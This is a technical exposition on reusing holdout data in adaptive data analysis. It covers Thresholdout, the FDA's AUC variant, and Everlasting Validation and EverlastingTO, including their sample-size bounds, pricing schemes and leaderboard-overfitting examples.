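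For a useless attribute, the difference between the two correlations has a standard deviation of 0.014, well below the threshold, so the server usually returns the correlation on S. The filter on T therefore removes hardly any attributes. The analyst ends up with roughly the 500 attributes that look best on S alone, and the classifier's score on S rises to about 70%. But its score on T stays near 50%, and the gap is large enough to ensure that the server reports the score on T.

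A server that always answered 50% would also have passed this test, so Dwork and colleagues ran another in which 20 of the attributes were weakly correlated with the label. Their means were shifted from zero by 0.06 standard deviations in the direction of the label. A classifier that combined those 20 attributes would be right 61% of the time. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier and did not overfit. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation and the bootstrap, two common ways of reusing data, would not have prevented the original problem, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to test the result.

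None of this tests the theorem, because Dwork and colleagues chose lower parameters than the proof requires. A threshold of 0.04 corresponds to a tolerance of 0.053. At that tolerance, with β = 0.05, the bound with explicit constants would require about 3.7 million test examples for the 10,000 correlations and one final score, even with a budget of one. The simulation used 10,000 test examples. So the method can work far outside the range the theory covers, at least against an analyst who follows a fixed procedure and is not trying to break it.

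### Medical classifiers that keep changing

Software that reads medical images raises the same problem. A manufacturer releases a classifier, gathers more cases and retrains it, and each new version needs checking. *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk, 2018) describes new, independent test data for each evaluation as the ideal. But every new test set needs more patients and more expert labels, so reuse is attractive.

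Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues (2021), in *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms*, adapted Thresholdout to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which such evaluations often use. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is not a statistical query, because it compares pairs of cases, but Thresholdout can still handle it because the privacy argument requires only a limit on how much one example can change the result. For the AUC, that limit depends on the size of the smaller group. In a test set of 1,000 scans with 50 diseased patients, replacing one diseased case with another can change the AUC by up to 1/50, but the accuracy by only 1/1,000. The same privacy guarantee therefore requires about twenty times as much noise for the AUC.

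The code that accompanies the paper, DIDSR's *ThresholdoutAUC*, comes from a research division of the US Food and Drug Administration and documents the design. Each simulation run trains five types of classifier (logistic regression with and without regularisation, a linear support vector machine, a random forest and AdaBoost) through 30 rounds of adaptive learning with a single test set. In every round, the simulated developer keeps the model with the best test result. There are three conditions:

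- The developer sees the plain AUC on the test set.
- The developer sees only the answers of the modified Thresholdout.
- An "oracle" knows from the start which few variables are truly predictive and has no need to select a model, which gives an upper limit on performance.

The code repeats the runs 100 times with different random numbers. Another experiment uses real head CT scans, in which the classifiers have to detect bleeding inside the skull.

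DIDSR reports that under these conditions the method substantially reduced overfitting to the test data, while the reported performance became slightly more uncertain. This is better evidence for practical use than the random-label experiment, because the simulated developer returns to the test set every round and the classifiers are of types used in practice. Still, thirty rounds is a short history compared with a public leaderboard, and the developer is again not an adversary.

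*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by some of the same researchers, starts from methods that report test results only on a coarse grid, count the modifications an adaptive developer might have considered, and correct for all of them. They find the standard correction too strict when most modifications are real improvements or closely resemble one another, and they develop versions that account for the correlation between modifications.

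### When the budget runs out

How long a budget lasts depends heavily on S. If developers train on S, a flexible classifier may score close to 100% there and much less on new data. The server then catches nearly every submission, including those from developers who have never seen a test score. Dwork and colleagues point out that the guarantee also holds for first estimates from any other source, so the organiser can use a second hidden sample or ask developers to submit their own estimates. They also describe a one-sided version that catches a query only if its average on S is too high, or only if it is too low, depending on which error matters.

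Even with a good S, the organiser has to choose B and m before the first query, because the noise scale depends on m and the size of the test set depends on both. If m is too low, the guarantee ends while there is still budget left. Setting m far above the actual number of queries is less of a problem, since m enters only through its logarithm.

Once the budget is gone, the server refuses every developer's queries. All developers share one budget, so one careless or malicious developer can use it up for everybody. Thresholdout has no prices to discourage this, and no rule for what happens next. The organiser can buy a new test set and start again, but the overall guarantee weakens with each repetition. If each test set has a failure probability of 0.05, the union bound on the probability that at least one of twenty fails is 1, which guarantees nothing. Woodworth and colleagues deal with these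 problems in two ways. One of them, EverlastingTO, keeps Thresholdout and gives each new dataset its own budget.

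## Everlasting Validation: how growing rounds keep every answer valid

Everlasting Validation, the main scheme of Woodworth and colleagues, has no overfitting budget. The server keeps two hidden samples, and a round ends at the first query for which the two samples give clearly different answers. The organiser then buys samples three times as large, publishes the old ones and starts the next round. With high probability, every answer the server ever gives is within the tolerance, however users behave.

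### One round, step by step

The procedure inside a round is called ValidationRound. It starts with two independent samples, S and T, of n examples each. Thresholdout lets developers see S, but here both samples stay hidden. The organiser also fixes a failure probability β for the round. Each query then goes through these steps:

1. The server computes the query's average on S and its average on T.
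2. If the two differ by more than τ/2, the round ends.
3. The round also ends if the server has already given (β/4)·exp(nτ²/8) answers, which is the cap for the round.
4. Otherwise the server returns the average on S plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² = τ²/(32·ln(8n²/β)). It redraws any noise value outside ±τ/4, so the noise never uses up more than a quarter of the tolerance.

Suppose the tolerance is τ = 0.1. A classifier that is right on 88% of S and 84% of T passes the check, and the server reports a value within 2.5 percentage points of 88%. A classifier that is right on 99% of S and 84% of T ends the round. A round that ends this way, before reaching its cap, has *halted prematurely*. The query that ended the round becomes the first query of the next one, where the server answers it using new data.

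A referee of the conference version by Woodworth and colleagues found the protocol very close to well-known ones. The most similar is EffectiveRounds, from Dwork and colleagues' first paper on the subject. An EffectiveRounds server has r samples for computing answers and a separate one for checking them. When a check fails, the server discards the sample it was answering from and moves on to the next. The checking sample must remain usable through up to r failures, so the server protects it with the sparse vector technique, and that sample needs 288 times as many examples as the other r samples combined. ValidationRound discards the checking sample too, after a single failure, so it can compare the two averages without adding noise. Buying new data also removes the limit of r failures.

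### Why every answer is accurate

Write E[q] for the population average of a query q, and a for the server's answer. The distance between them is at most the sum of three terms:

|a − E[q]| ≤ |noise| + |average on S − average on T| + |average on T − E[q]| ≤ τ/4 + τ/2 + τ/4 = τ.

Truncation bounds the first term and the check bounds the second. Only the third needs a probabilistic argument. Hoeffding's inequality would bound it if the developer chose queries independently of T, but the server uses T to check every query, and the developer learns from each answer that the check passed.

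To deal with this, Woodworth and colleagues imagine another server that never uses T. It answers every query with the average on S plus truncated noise, and it never stops. A developer who uses this server chooses queries independently of T, so for each query the average on T misses the population value by more than τ/4 with probability at most 2·exp(−nτ²/8). The two servers behave identically until a query would fail the check or exceed the cap. If the finished record is cut off just before the first such query, it therefore has exactly the same distribution as a record from the real server. The shortened record contains at most (β/4)·exp(nτ²/8) queries, so by the union bound the probability that the average on T misses by more than τ/4 on any of them is at most β/2.

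The counting argument behind SparseValidate also explains this. If the first failure ends the round, the only possible history before it is an unbroken run of passes. The failure reveals something about T, but by then the server has stopped using T.

This proof does not depend on S, so the answers would be just as valid if the server added no noise, or even if the organiser published S at the start. The server adds noise to stop rounds from ending too early. The noise uses up a quarter of the tolerance and does not make any answer more accurate.

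The guarantee is also no more precise than τ. A developer who overfits S slightly, stopping before the gap reaches τ/2, can get an inflated score that is still within the tolerance. So if two competitors' true accuracies differ by less than 2τ, the server may rank them in the wrong order even though both scores are within τ of the true values.

### Non-adaptive queries almost never end a round

A non-adaptive query is independent of both samples. Its average on each sample lies within τ/4 of the population value except with probability 2·exp(−nτ²/8). If both averages do, the check passes, so the query fails with probability at most 4·exp(−nτ²/8). Multiplying this by the cap gives β, which bounds the chance that any non-adaptive query halts the round prematurely, however many people send them. The bound also covers queries chosen after studying scores from earlier rounds, because those scores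 are independent of the current samples.

A smaller tolerance τ does not make users more likely to pay for a disagreement "due to pure noise", because Everlasting Validation makes the size of its first samples proportional to 1/τ². With an overall β of 0.05, a gap of τ/2 in the first round is nearly seven standard deviations for a classifier that is right half the time, whatever the value of τ, and it is more in later rounds. Another referee had worried about such payments, especially when τ is small, and asked for simulations of different kinds of users, but the paper contains none.

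### Why it takes about n² adaptive queries

The majority-vote attack shows what the noise achieves. The attack exploits the small chance deviations of random classifiers' scores from 50%. Noise partly hides these deviations, so the developer flips some of the wrong classifiers. If the number of classifiers k is small compared with n, the vote's false gain on S falls by a factor of √(1 + 4nσ²). To open up a gap of τ/2 between S and T, the developer now needs about

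k = (π²τ²n/4)·(1 + 4nσ²)

submissions. Because σ shrinks only very slowly as n grows, the second term in the last bracket soon dominates, and k grows almost like n² instead of n. With a million examples in each sample, τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the noise raises the number of submissions from about 25,000 to about 970,000. When the developer then submits the majority vote, the check fails, the organiser buys new samples, and the server reports a score near 50%.

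This is only one attack. To cover every strategy, Woodworth and colleagues use differential privacy, and they begin with noise that is not truncated. By the composition formula for Gaussian noise, if

M ≤ n²τ⁴ / (175,760·ln²(8n²/β)),

the queries of a user who has seen M answers are (ε, δ)-private functions of S with ε = τ/52 and δ = β/(8n²). A transfer theorem that Dwork and colleagues quote from Nissim and Stemmer then puts each query's average on S within 13ε of its population value, except with a small probability. Since 13ε is τ/4 and the averages on T are also within τ/4, the check passes. The chance that any of the M queries halts the round prematurely is at most β.

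This transfer theorem also requires n to be at least 2·ln(8/δ)/ε². With the values above, this is 5,408·ln(64n²/β)/τ² examples, over 300 times the size of the first samples in Everlasting Validation. The sample size therefore has to triple at least six times before the proof applies. In earlier rounds, the theory doesn't rule out an adaptive user causing a halt after a few queries, although the answers remain accurate in every round.

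### Why the noise has to be truncated

With the chosen σ, an ordinary Gaussian draw falls outside ±τ/4 with probability at most β/(4n²). That is negligible for a user who makes fewer than n² queries. But the cap allows exponentially many queries in a round, and with that many draws, some would be large enough to make an answer inaccurate.

The organiser could prevent this by lowering σ until even the largest draw stayed within τ/4. That σ would be about 1/(2√n), which is no larger than the chance deviations the noise is meant to hide. At that level, 4nσ² is 1, and the majority-vote attack needs only twice as many submissions as it does without noise. Truncation allows a larger σ while still preventing any single draw from making an answer too inaccurate.

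Truncation weakens the privacy guarantee because some answers that are possible with one dataset become impossible with its neighbour. Woodworth and colleagues address this by comparing the truncated draws with ordinary Gaussian ones. If a user makes M < n² queries, all the ordinary draws stay within ±τ/4 except with probability β/4. Apart from that small chance, the user sees exactly what a server with ordinary Gaussian noise would return, so the proof for such a server also applies here.

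This reduces the number of examples needed to serve adaptive and non-adaptive users from the same samples. Thresholdout's sample size multiplies a factor for overfitting queries by a factor for the total number of queries, m. In ValidationRound the two requirements are separate, so each sample needs only the larger of 8·ln(4m/β)/τ² examples, for m queries in total, and about 419·√M·ln(8n²/β)/τ² examples, for a user who makes M adaptive queries.

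### Whose queries count towards M

M is the number of queries from one *autonomous user*, a person or group whose queries depend on their own earlier answers but not on anyone else's. The privacy used up by answers to other people therefore doesn't matter here, and any number of them can query the same samples without bringing this user closer to a halt. Woodworth and colleagues attribute the improvement over Thresholdout to this definition and truncation.

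The server doesn't have to identify who belongs to which group or detect whether a query is adaptive. The definition of an autonomous user matters only for the proof, but it is stricter than the word "user" suggests. If scores appear on a public leaderboard and everybody reacts to them, the whole community is one autonomous user and all of its queries count towards M. The accuracy guarantee holds for any pattern of influence, but the guarantee that a user won't cause a premature halt may then cover only a few queries per person.

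### Chaining the rounds

Everlasting Validation runs ValidationRound again and again. The organiser chooses an overall β and begins with N₀ = 18·ln(8/β)/τ² examples in each of S and T, and with β₀ = β/2 as the share of the first round. Whenever a round ends, for either reason, the organiser buys two new samples and sets

N_{t+1} = 3·N_t and β_{t+1} = β_t/2.

Users' fees pay for every purchase after the first. The server then restarts with the query that was waiting.

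| Round t | Examples in each of S and T | Share β_t | Largest chance of an inaccurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | N₀ | β/2 | β/4 |
| 1 | 3·N₀ | β/4 | β/8 |
| 2 | 9·N₀ | β/8 | β/16 |
| 3 | 27·N₀ | β/16 | β/32 |

The accuracy proof for a single round allows any rule for choosing queries, including one that depends on everything that happened in earlier rounds, because the new samples are independent of all of it. The union bound over the rounds therefore only has to add up the last column:

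β/4 + β/8 + β/16 + … = β/2.

With probability at least 1 − β/2, every answer the server ever gives is within τ of the population value. This guarantee doesn't depend on the number of rounds or queries, so the organiser doesn't have to know either in advance. However, the organiser has to draw every sample from the same population. If the population changes, answers are still accurate for the population the current samples came from, but scores from different rounds are no longer comparable.

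Because the guarantee covers all answers at once, it also works for hypothesis tests. Suppose a null hypothesis gives a query the average e, and the researcher rejects it whenever the server's answer is more than τ away from e. Then the family-wise error rate over all tests ever run is at most β/2, even if earlier results suggested the later hypotheses. The quality-preserving database lacks this protection. In return, researchers lose control over power. When the answers are accurate, a test is certain to detect an effect only if the true average differs from e by more than 2τ, and users cannot pay extra to detect a smaller one.

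### Shrinking shares and growing samples

The shares have to shrink because the rounds never end. If every round gave an inaccurate answer with the same probability b, independently of the others, the chance of no inaccurate answer in t rounds would be (1 − b)^t, which tends to zero however small b is. Any sequence of shares with a finite sum avoids this. Halving the share each round is a simple choice and has little downside here.

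Halving required a lot of extra data in the quality-preserving database, where it happened at every test. In Everlasting Validation the share halves only once per round, and a round can contain an enormous number of queries. Keeping the cap (β_t/4)·exp(N_tτ²/8) the same after each halving takes 8·ln 2/τ², or about 5.5/τ², more examples in each sample. The first tripling adds more than 13 times that amount, and every later tripling adds three times as much as the one before.

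If every sample were the same size, the cap would halve each round. For β = 0.05 it starts at about 570, so after ten rounds the server could not answer a single query. Adding 5.5/τ² examples to the sample size each round would keep the scheme valid for ever, but the organiser would need ever larger samples to answer the same 570 queries per round. Tripling the sample size each round is far more than validity requires. Because the sample size is in the exponent, each cap is larger than the cube of the previous one, and the server can answer over two trillion queries in the second round. The bound on adaptive queries depends on the square of the sample size, so it grows almost ninefold per round.

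The endless series of shares matters less in practice than in the theorem. Twenty triplings multiply the size of the first samples by 3.5 billion, so no real server will reach a twentieth. An organiser who split β/2 equally among twenty rounds would be just as safe. But halving the share each round has so little downside that there is no good reason to plan for a last round.

### What happens to the used data

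When a round ends, the organiser can publish S and T as training data. Developers may then use these examples however they like, since the server will never use them for another answer. Woodworth and colleagues intend developers to explore, train and tune on public data and to use the server only to confirm a model's performance. The releases add to that public data, and they also let developers with little money benefit from rounds that other people's adaptive queries ended. During the second round, a quarter of all the data bought so far is public, and in later rounds the proportion approaches a third. Woodworth and colleagues note that a small change to the prices would alter this proportion.

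They also concede that readers may object to discarding test data, and that adding each purchase to the existing samples might be more practical. The loss is limited because the sample size triples from one round to the next. All the earlier rounds together contain fewer than N_t examples and the current round has 2·N_t, so keeping everything would enlarge the current sample by less than half.

The larger obstacle was the proof. When a round stops early, a user has usually found a query that overfits S, and adding new examples to S would only dilute the error. The failed check has also revealed something about T, so the proof can no longer rely on the imaginary server that never looks at T. From then on, privacy would have to protect both samples. The transfer theorems available at the time assumed that the sample was complete before the first query, but here the answers help determine when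 new examples arrive. Woodworth and colleagues wrote that existing techniques based on differential privacy did "not appear to suffice" for such a scheme and left it to future work. Marchant and Rubinstein (2024) later proved the first guarantees for samples that grow while in use, in *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data*.

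## What Everlasting Validation charges, and what its constants imply

The organiser of an Everlasting Validation server pays for the first pair of samples, and users pay for every later pair. Woodworth and colleagues express all prices as numbers of examples, so a price of 96 is the cost of collecting and labelling 96 new examples. They assume this cost never changes.

### The two prices

Every answered query pays a *low price*. For the i-th query since the server opened, it is

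(96/τ²)/i

samples, whoever sends the query and whatever it asks. The count i carries on from one round to the next, so the low price only ever falls.

A user whose query ends round t early also pays a *high price*. The next S and T will have 3N_t examples each, or 6N_t in total, and the user pays 6N_t minus the fees that the server has collected but not yet spent. If those fees already cover the purchase, the user pays nothing extra.

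At a tolerance of τ = 0.1 and an overall failure probability of β = 0.05, the organiser first buys 36·ln(8/β)/τ² samples, or about 18,270, split equally between S and T. Everlasting Validation charges the price of 9,600 samples for the first query, 960 for the tenth and 96 for the hundredth. From the 9,601st query on, it charges less than the price of one sample.

| Round t | Examples in S | Most answers the round can give | Highest price for an early halt |
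|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,135 | 569 | 54,800 |
| 1 | 27,406 | 2.4 trillion | 164,400 |
| 2 | 82,218 | about 7 × 10^41 | 493,300 |

The actual price of a halt depends heavily on when it happens. In round 0, the low prices add up to 54,800 samples after 169 answers, so from then on an early halt costs nothing extra. In round 1, the low price has fallen so far that it would take more than four billion queries at that price to pay for the next purchase. If round 0 ended without anyone paying the high price, a halt still costs about 125,000 samples after 10,000 queries in total, and about 81,000 after a million.

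These amounts are large compared with many real test sets. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition built on abstract reasoning puzzles, had by 2024 reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. At τ = 0.1, the low prices for 10,000 queries would pay for 94,000 tasks. But even if all 10,000 queries had been non-adaptive, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee scores from 100 tasks only to within 25 percentage points.

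### Why the fees always cover the next purchase

If a round halts early, the user who causes the halt pays whatever the server still needs to fund the next round. If a round reaches its cap, the last query may come from somebody who has done nothing to overfit the samples and should not have to pay for the next purchase. Woodworth and colleagues therefore chose the low price so that the fees from a full round alone cover the next one.

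The cap is exponential in the sample size, while the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows only with the logarithm of the number of terms. A price proportional to 1/i therefore brings in revenue that grows in proportion to the sample size, as the purchases do. To check the constant, let B be the number of queries answered before round t, and I the cap for that round. For any round after the first, the low prices in a full round add up to about

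(96/τ²)·ln((B + I)/B).

The cap I is (β_t/4)·exp(N_tτ²/8). Caps grow fast enough from round to round that B is at most (β_t/4)·exp(N_tτ²/16), which has half the exponent. The ratio I/B is then at least exp(N_tτ²/16), so its logarithm is at least N_tτ²/16. The fees therefore total at least (96/τ²)·(N_tτ²/16), which equals 6N_t because 96 is 6 × 16.

The printed proof treats the logarithm as a lower bound on the sum, but the sum is very slightly smaller. The conclusion still holds because the actual B is far below the limit used for it. At the example settings, a full round 0 collects enough fees to buy about 66,500 samples, and 54,800 are needed. A full round 1 collects enough for about 213,000, and 164,400 are needed.

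### What non-adaptive users pay

A non-adaptive query ends round t early with probability at most β_t, counting all such queries in the round together. The shares β_t add up to β, so with probability at least 1 − β no non-adaptive user ever pays the high price. That leaves the low prices. A user's j-th query is at best the j-th query on the server, so M non-adaptive queries cost at most

(96/τ²)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) ≤ (96/τ²)·(1 + ln M).

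For a thousand queries at τ = 0.1, the bound is about 75,900 samples. Only a user who has the server to themselves from the start is charged close to that. Everlasting Validation charges such a user 49,800 samples for a hundred queries. If a hundred users send a hundred queries each, it charges them an average of 940 each, and it charges a newcomer 96 in total for the next hundred. Because early users are charged so much more than later ones, an organiser might have to subsidise the first few dozen queries to attract any users.

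### What adaptive users pay

An autonomous user needs on the order of N_t²τ⁴ queries, up to logarithmic factors, to end round t early. A user who makes M queries in total can therefore end only those rounds in which N_t is at most about √M/τ². The high price is at most 6N_t, so it is also of order √M/τ². If the user has ended several rounds, the prices for ending the earlier ones add up to at most half the maximum price for ending the last, because the sample sizes triple.

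The whole bill is therefore on the order of √M/τ², again up to logarithmic factors, except with probability β. Woodworth and colleagues print the bound

1,890·√M·ln²(16M²/β)/τ².

One of the two logarithms appears only because the analysis multiplies the largest high price by the number of rounds instead of using the tripling. The average cost per query falls like 1/√M, but a single query can cost as much as √M. The guarantee limits a user's total cost, and the user can't know in advance which query will bring the large charge.

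### Could another scheme charge less?

If only one user ever comes, that user's fees must pay for everything the server buys after the first purchase, so a lower bound on the number of samples is also a lower bound on the user's total cost, apart from the organiser's initial contribution. *More General Queries and Less Generalization Error in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) states that even M non-adaptive queries require on the order of ln M/τ² samples. The cost to non-adaptive users therefore grows at the lowest possible rate, and only the constant could improve. It could fall a long way, since it is 96 here and 1/2 in the Hoeffding formula for a fixed list of queries.

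For adaptive queries, the scheme matches the general lower bound, √M/τ, in its growth with M, up to logarithmic factors, but may overcharge by a factor of 1/τ. *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization* (Nissim, Smith and colleagues, 2018) shows why a scheme of this kind can't avoid that factor. The result applies to servers with *post hoc generalisation*, which means that nobody who sees the answers can find a query whose average on the sample is far from its population average. An accurate server with this property needs √M/τ² samples, up to logarithmic factors. Everlasting Validation needs the property for S because a round continues only as long as the averages on S and T agree.

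These lower bounds apply to servers that must work for any population. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) describes an exception in which the number of samples grows only with ln M, even for adaptive queries and with realistic computing power. It covers cases where the server and the developers can both generate typical inputs and only the labels are unknown, as in some simulations and designed experiments. The server keeps a rough model of the data and corrects it only when the model's answer is too far from the test-set average. It needs only a limited number of corrections, so few histories are possible and a union bound can cover them all, much as in SparseValidate. However, the sample size grows like 1/τ⁴ instead of 1/τ². Few organisers of image or text benchmarks know how to generate their inputs, so the √M requirement still applies to most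 of them.

### The adaptive guarantee with its constants

These statements about growth leave out the constants. The third column of the table gives the number of queries that an autonomous user can safely make in a round, calculated from the earlier formula with its constant of 175,760. For comparison, the last column shows roughly how many random classifiers the majority-vote attack needs before its combined classifier ends the round.

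| Round t | Examples in S | Adaptive queries according to the formula | Submissions for the majority-vote attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,135 | 0.00008 | 330 |
| 1 | 27,406 | 0.0006 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 2.2 million | 1.9 | 4 million |
| 8 | 60 million | 920 | 2.4 billion |

The formula allows no queries until S holds more than a million examples, which first happens in round 5. (A user's first query is safe regardless, because it can't depend on any earlier score and so counts as non-adaptive.) The transfer theorem requires an even larger S, and at these settings S reaches that size only in round 8. By then the organiser and the users will have bought nearly 180 million examples.

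Data splitting does far better at this scale. With 378 fresh examples per query, the first purchase of 18,270 is enough for 48 adaptive queries at the same tolerance and failure probability. Splitting can also go on for ever if the organiser gives later queries smaller shares of β. Marchant and Rubinstein state the condition for splits of unequal size, which is that the terms exp(−2n_jτ²) add up to β/2, where n_j is the number of examples for query j. If query j gets the share 6β/(π²j²), it needs

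ln(π²j²/(3β))/(2τ²)

examples: 209 for the first query, 670 for the hundredth and 1,130 for the ten-thousandth. Users know this price in advance and never face a penalty. For non-adaptive users, Everlasting Validation has the lower price from the 20th query on and soon becomes much cheaper. For adaptive users, the printed cost bound drops below the cost of splitting only after about 50 billion queries.

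None of this affects the accuracy guarantee, which holds from the first query in round 0, however adaptive the users are. But at realistic sizes, the scheme gives adaptive users no useful limit on what they will pay.

Woodworth and colleagues concede that the constants are large and pessimistic, and they expect a tighter analysis and more refined pricing to reduce them. The last two columns of the table leave room for this. In round 8 the guarantee and the attack differ by a factor of more than two million, and the number of queries needed to end the round lies between them. An attacker who is the server's only user would end round 0 after about 330 submissions and round 1 after 1,500 more, and would be charged about 219,000 samples for roughly 1,870 answers. Splitting would need over a million samples for the same number of answers. The proof does not rule out that a cleverer attacker could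 end rounds sooner.

Later work on Gaussian noise also suggests that the constants can shrink. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) improved the worst-case error bounds and compared them with the error that a concrete attack produces. With 5,000 examples and up to 50,000 queries, the bounds were within a factor of 2.5 of the attack's error.

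By a rough calculation, using the transfer theorem of Jung and colleagues and retuning the noise would also lower the number of examples S needs for 100 adaptive queries, from over 20 million to about three million. That is still far more than the 41,500 that splitting needs. Much of the remaining gap exists because the scheme allows the average on S to differ from the population value by only a quarter of the tolerance.

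Nobody knows what ordinary developers would pay, since their behaviour falls between a fixed list of queries and a deliberate attack. Woodworth and colleagues did not run experiments on this because there is no accepted description of a typical or "slightly adaptive" user. In his later retrospective, Rosset lists three practical problems with the scheme: the large constants, the large initial dataset and the lack of an upper limit on the penalty.

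### Who pays the high price

Woodworth and colleagues present the high price as a charge on harmful adaptivity, which gives developers a reason to tune on public data. A rich user can afford many halts but can't buy an inflated score, because each halt leads to a valid answer from new data.

This argument works best when the person who pays has also done the adapting. On a public leaderboard, these are often different people. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), everybody can see Kaggle's public rankings, and participants who tune their models purely to improve their public scores risk overfitting the test set behind them. Since the whole community then counts as one autonomous user, the cost guarantee limits only the total it pays, not how its members divide it. Under the scheme's rules, the person whose query ends the round pays the entire high price.

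The majority-vote attack shows how uneven the charges can be. Suppose round 0 ends after about 330 queries, and 1,500 people then submit one weak classifier each in round 1. Each of them pays between 5 and 29 samples. Another entrant reads the leaderboard, combines the published classifiers into a majority vote, as many honest competitors would, and is charged about 141,000 samples. The 1,500 published scores made the overfitting possible, and the last entrant only combined them. This entrant also cannot check the price beforehand, because both samples are hidden and the server sets the price only after it receives the query.

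The charge can also be too lenient. In round 0, anyone who ends the round after the 169th answer avoids the high price, because other users' ordinary fees have already paid for the new data. Non-adaptive users never pay the high price, but their fees can subsidise the users who end a round.

One referee of the paper by Woodworth and colleagues called the pricing "a bit extreme", and another objected to the word "fair" in the title. The scheme also assumes that users pay what they owe. An organiser would probably have to demand a large deposit before accepting a query, since a user who owed 141,000 samples might abandon the account. That deposit would shut out many of the users the low price is meant to help.

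Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes, supply the data for free. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the benefit goes mainly to companies with proprietary models. Some of these companies tested several private variants and published only the best. The paper proposes a strict cap on the number of private variants per provider and a ban on withdrawing results. On a site open to anyone, people could get around such a cap by opening extra accounts. The cap seems easier to enforce when most submissions come from a few well-known companies, and it doesn't expose anyone to an unpredictable bill.

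A less drastic change would keep the prices but spread the cost of a halt over more queries. Woodworth and colleagues leave open whether this is possible without raising the total. Their second scheme, EverlastingTO, limits the price of each query but costs more in total.

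## EverlastingTO: a separate overfitting budget for each round

Everlasting Validation ends a round at the first query it catches overfitting, and the user who sent that query pays the remaining cost of the next pair of samples. In EverlastingTO, Woodworth and colleagues replace ValidationRound with Thresholdout, so a round can continue after catching many such queries. The sender of each caught query pays an equal share of the next purchase, and users know that share before sending any queries.

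### The schedule

The organiser chooses the tolerance τ, the overall failure probability β, a first sample size n and a parameter p between 0 and 1. In round t, counted from zero, the server holds two samples S and T and runs Thresholdout on them with these settings:

- Each sample has N_t = n·e^t examples.
- The round's share of the failure probability is β_t = ((e−1)/e)·β·e^(−t).
- The overfitting budget is B_t = τ⁴·N_t^(2−2p)/(K·L_t), where K is a large constant and L_t = ln(1664·ln(208/τ)/(τβ_t)).
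- The cap on all queries together is M_t = (β_t/4)·exp(2·N_t^p).

Samples grow by a factor of e per round, whereas Everlasting Validation triples them. The shares β_t add up to β because 1 + 1/e + 1/e² + … equals e/(e−1). As in Everlasting Validation, a union bound over the rounds guarantees that all answers are accurate with probability at least 1 − β.

A query that passes the check costs 2N_{t+1}/M_t examples. A query that Thresholdout catches costs 2N_{t+1}/B_t. Both prices depend only on the round.

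### Either ending pays for the next round

The next S and T have N_{t+1} examples each, so the server needs 2N_{t+1} examples. If the round ends because the budget has run out, B_t users have each contributed 2N_{t+1}/B_t examples, which adds up to 2N_{t+1}. If it ends at the cap, M_t users have each contributed at least 2N_{t+1}/M_t, which adds up to at least 2N_{t+1}. The second case requires B_t to be no larger than M_t, since otherwise a caught query would require fewer examples than one that passes.

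Thresholdout stops when less than one unit of budget remains, so with B_t = 1.9 it stops after a single caught query, when the server has collected little more than half of what it needs. The organiser should therefore round B_t down to a whole number before setting the price. By contrast, a round that reaches its cap just as its budget runs out collects almost 4N_{t+1}, almost twice the cost of the next purchase. Everlasting Validation deducts ordinary fees from the penalty, but EverlastingTO does not, so an organiser could use the surplus to lower later prices.

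### How p divides the sample

Thresholdout needs a sample of order √B·ln(M)/τ² to answer M queries while catching overfitting in at most B of them. For a given sample size, a larger M therefore means a smaller B. EverlastingTO sets ln(M_t) to about 2·N_t^p, so √B_t is of order τ²·N_t^(1−p). When p is near 0, the overfitting budget B_t grows nearly like N_t², but the query cap M_t grows slowly. A larger p makes the cap grow faster and the budget more slowly.

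The costs follow from the same division. Suppose nobody overfits. To answer M queries, the server needs samples large enough that N^p is about ln M, so N is about ln^(1/p) M. All purchases up to that point add up to a small multiple of N, and no user can pay more than all of them together. Woodworth and colleagues give the bound for M non-adaptive queries as

2e³·ln^(1/p)(eM/((e−1)β)),

which holds with probability at least 1 − β, because Thresholdout is unlikely ever to catch a non-adaptive query. For p = 1/4, β = 0.05 and a thousand queries, this is 463,000 examples. The corresponding bound for Everlasting Validation at τ = 0.1 was 75,900.

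In the worst case, the server catches every one of B adaptive queries. For p below 2/3, Woodworth and colleagues bound the total cost of these queries by a quantity of order B^(1/(2−3p)). Data splitting costs about B, up to a logarithmic factor, so this bound is an improvement only if its exponent is below 1, which requires p below 1/3.

### A better exponent

The exponent 1/(2−3p) comes from a loose step in the proof, and a small change improves it. (The following derivation is not in the paper.)

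If a user's B-th query falls in round T, that user's queries alone have used up the budgets of all earlier rounds. Those budgets add up to at least order τ⁴·N_T^(2−2p)/T. The T in the denominator appears because L_t rises by 1 each round, as the shares β_t shrink. Woodworth and colleagues then replace T with the larger quantity N_T^p, which changes the exponent from 2 − 2p to 2 − 3p.

But T is far smaller than N_T^p. The samples grow by a factor of e per round, so T = ln(N_T/n). With this value, B is at least of order τ⁴·N_T^(2−2p)/ln N_T. Solving for N_T gives a total cost of order

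B^(1/(2−2p)),

up to logarithmic factors and for a fixed tolerance.

| p | Cost of M non-adaptive queries | Cost of B adaptive queries, as printed | Cost of B adaptive queries, as derived here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ln^10 M | B^0.59 | B^0.56 |
| 1/4 | ln^4 M | B^0.80 | B^0.67 |
| 1/3 | ln^3 M | B | B^0.75 |
| 0.4 | ln^2.5 M | B^1.25 | B^0.83 |
| 1/2 | ln^2 M | B^2 | B |

With this change, EverlastingTO beats data splitting for p below 1/2, instead of only below 1/3. The change also restores the benefit of the tighter Thresholdout analysis. Under the older bound, where the sample size grows with ln^1.5(M), the budget would have been of order N^(2−3p), and a careful proof would already have given B^(1/(2−3p)).

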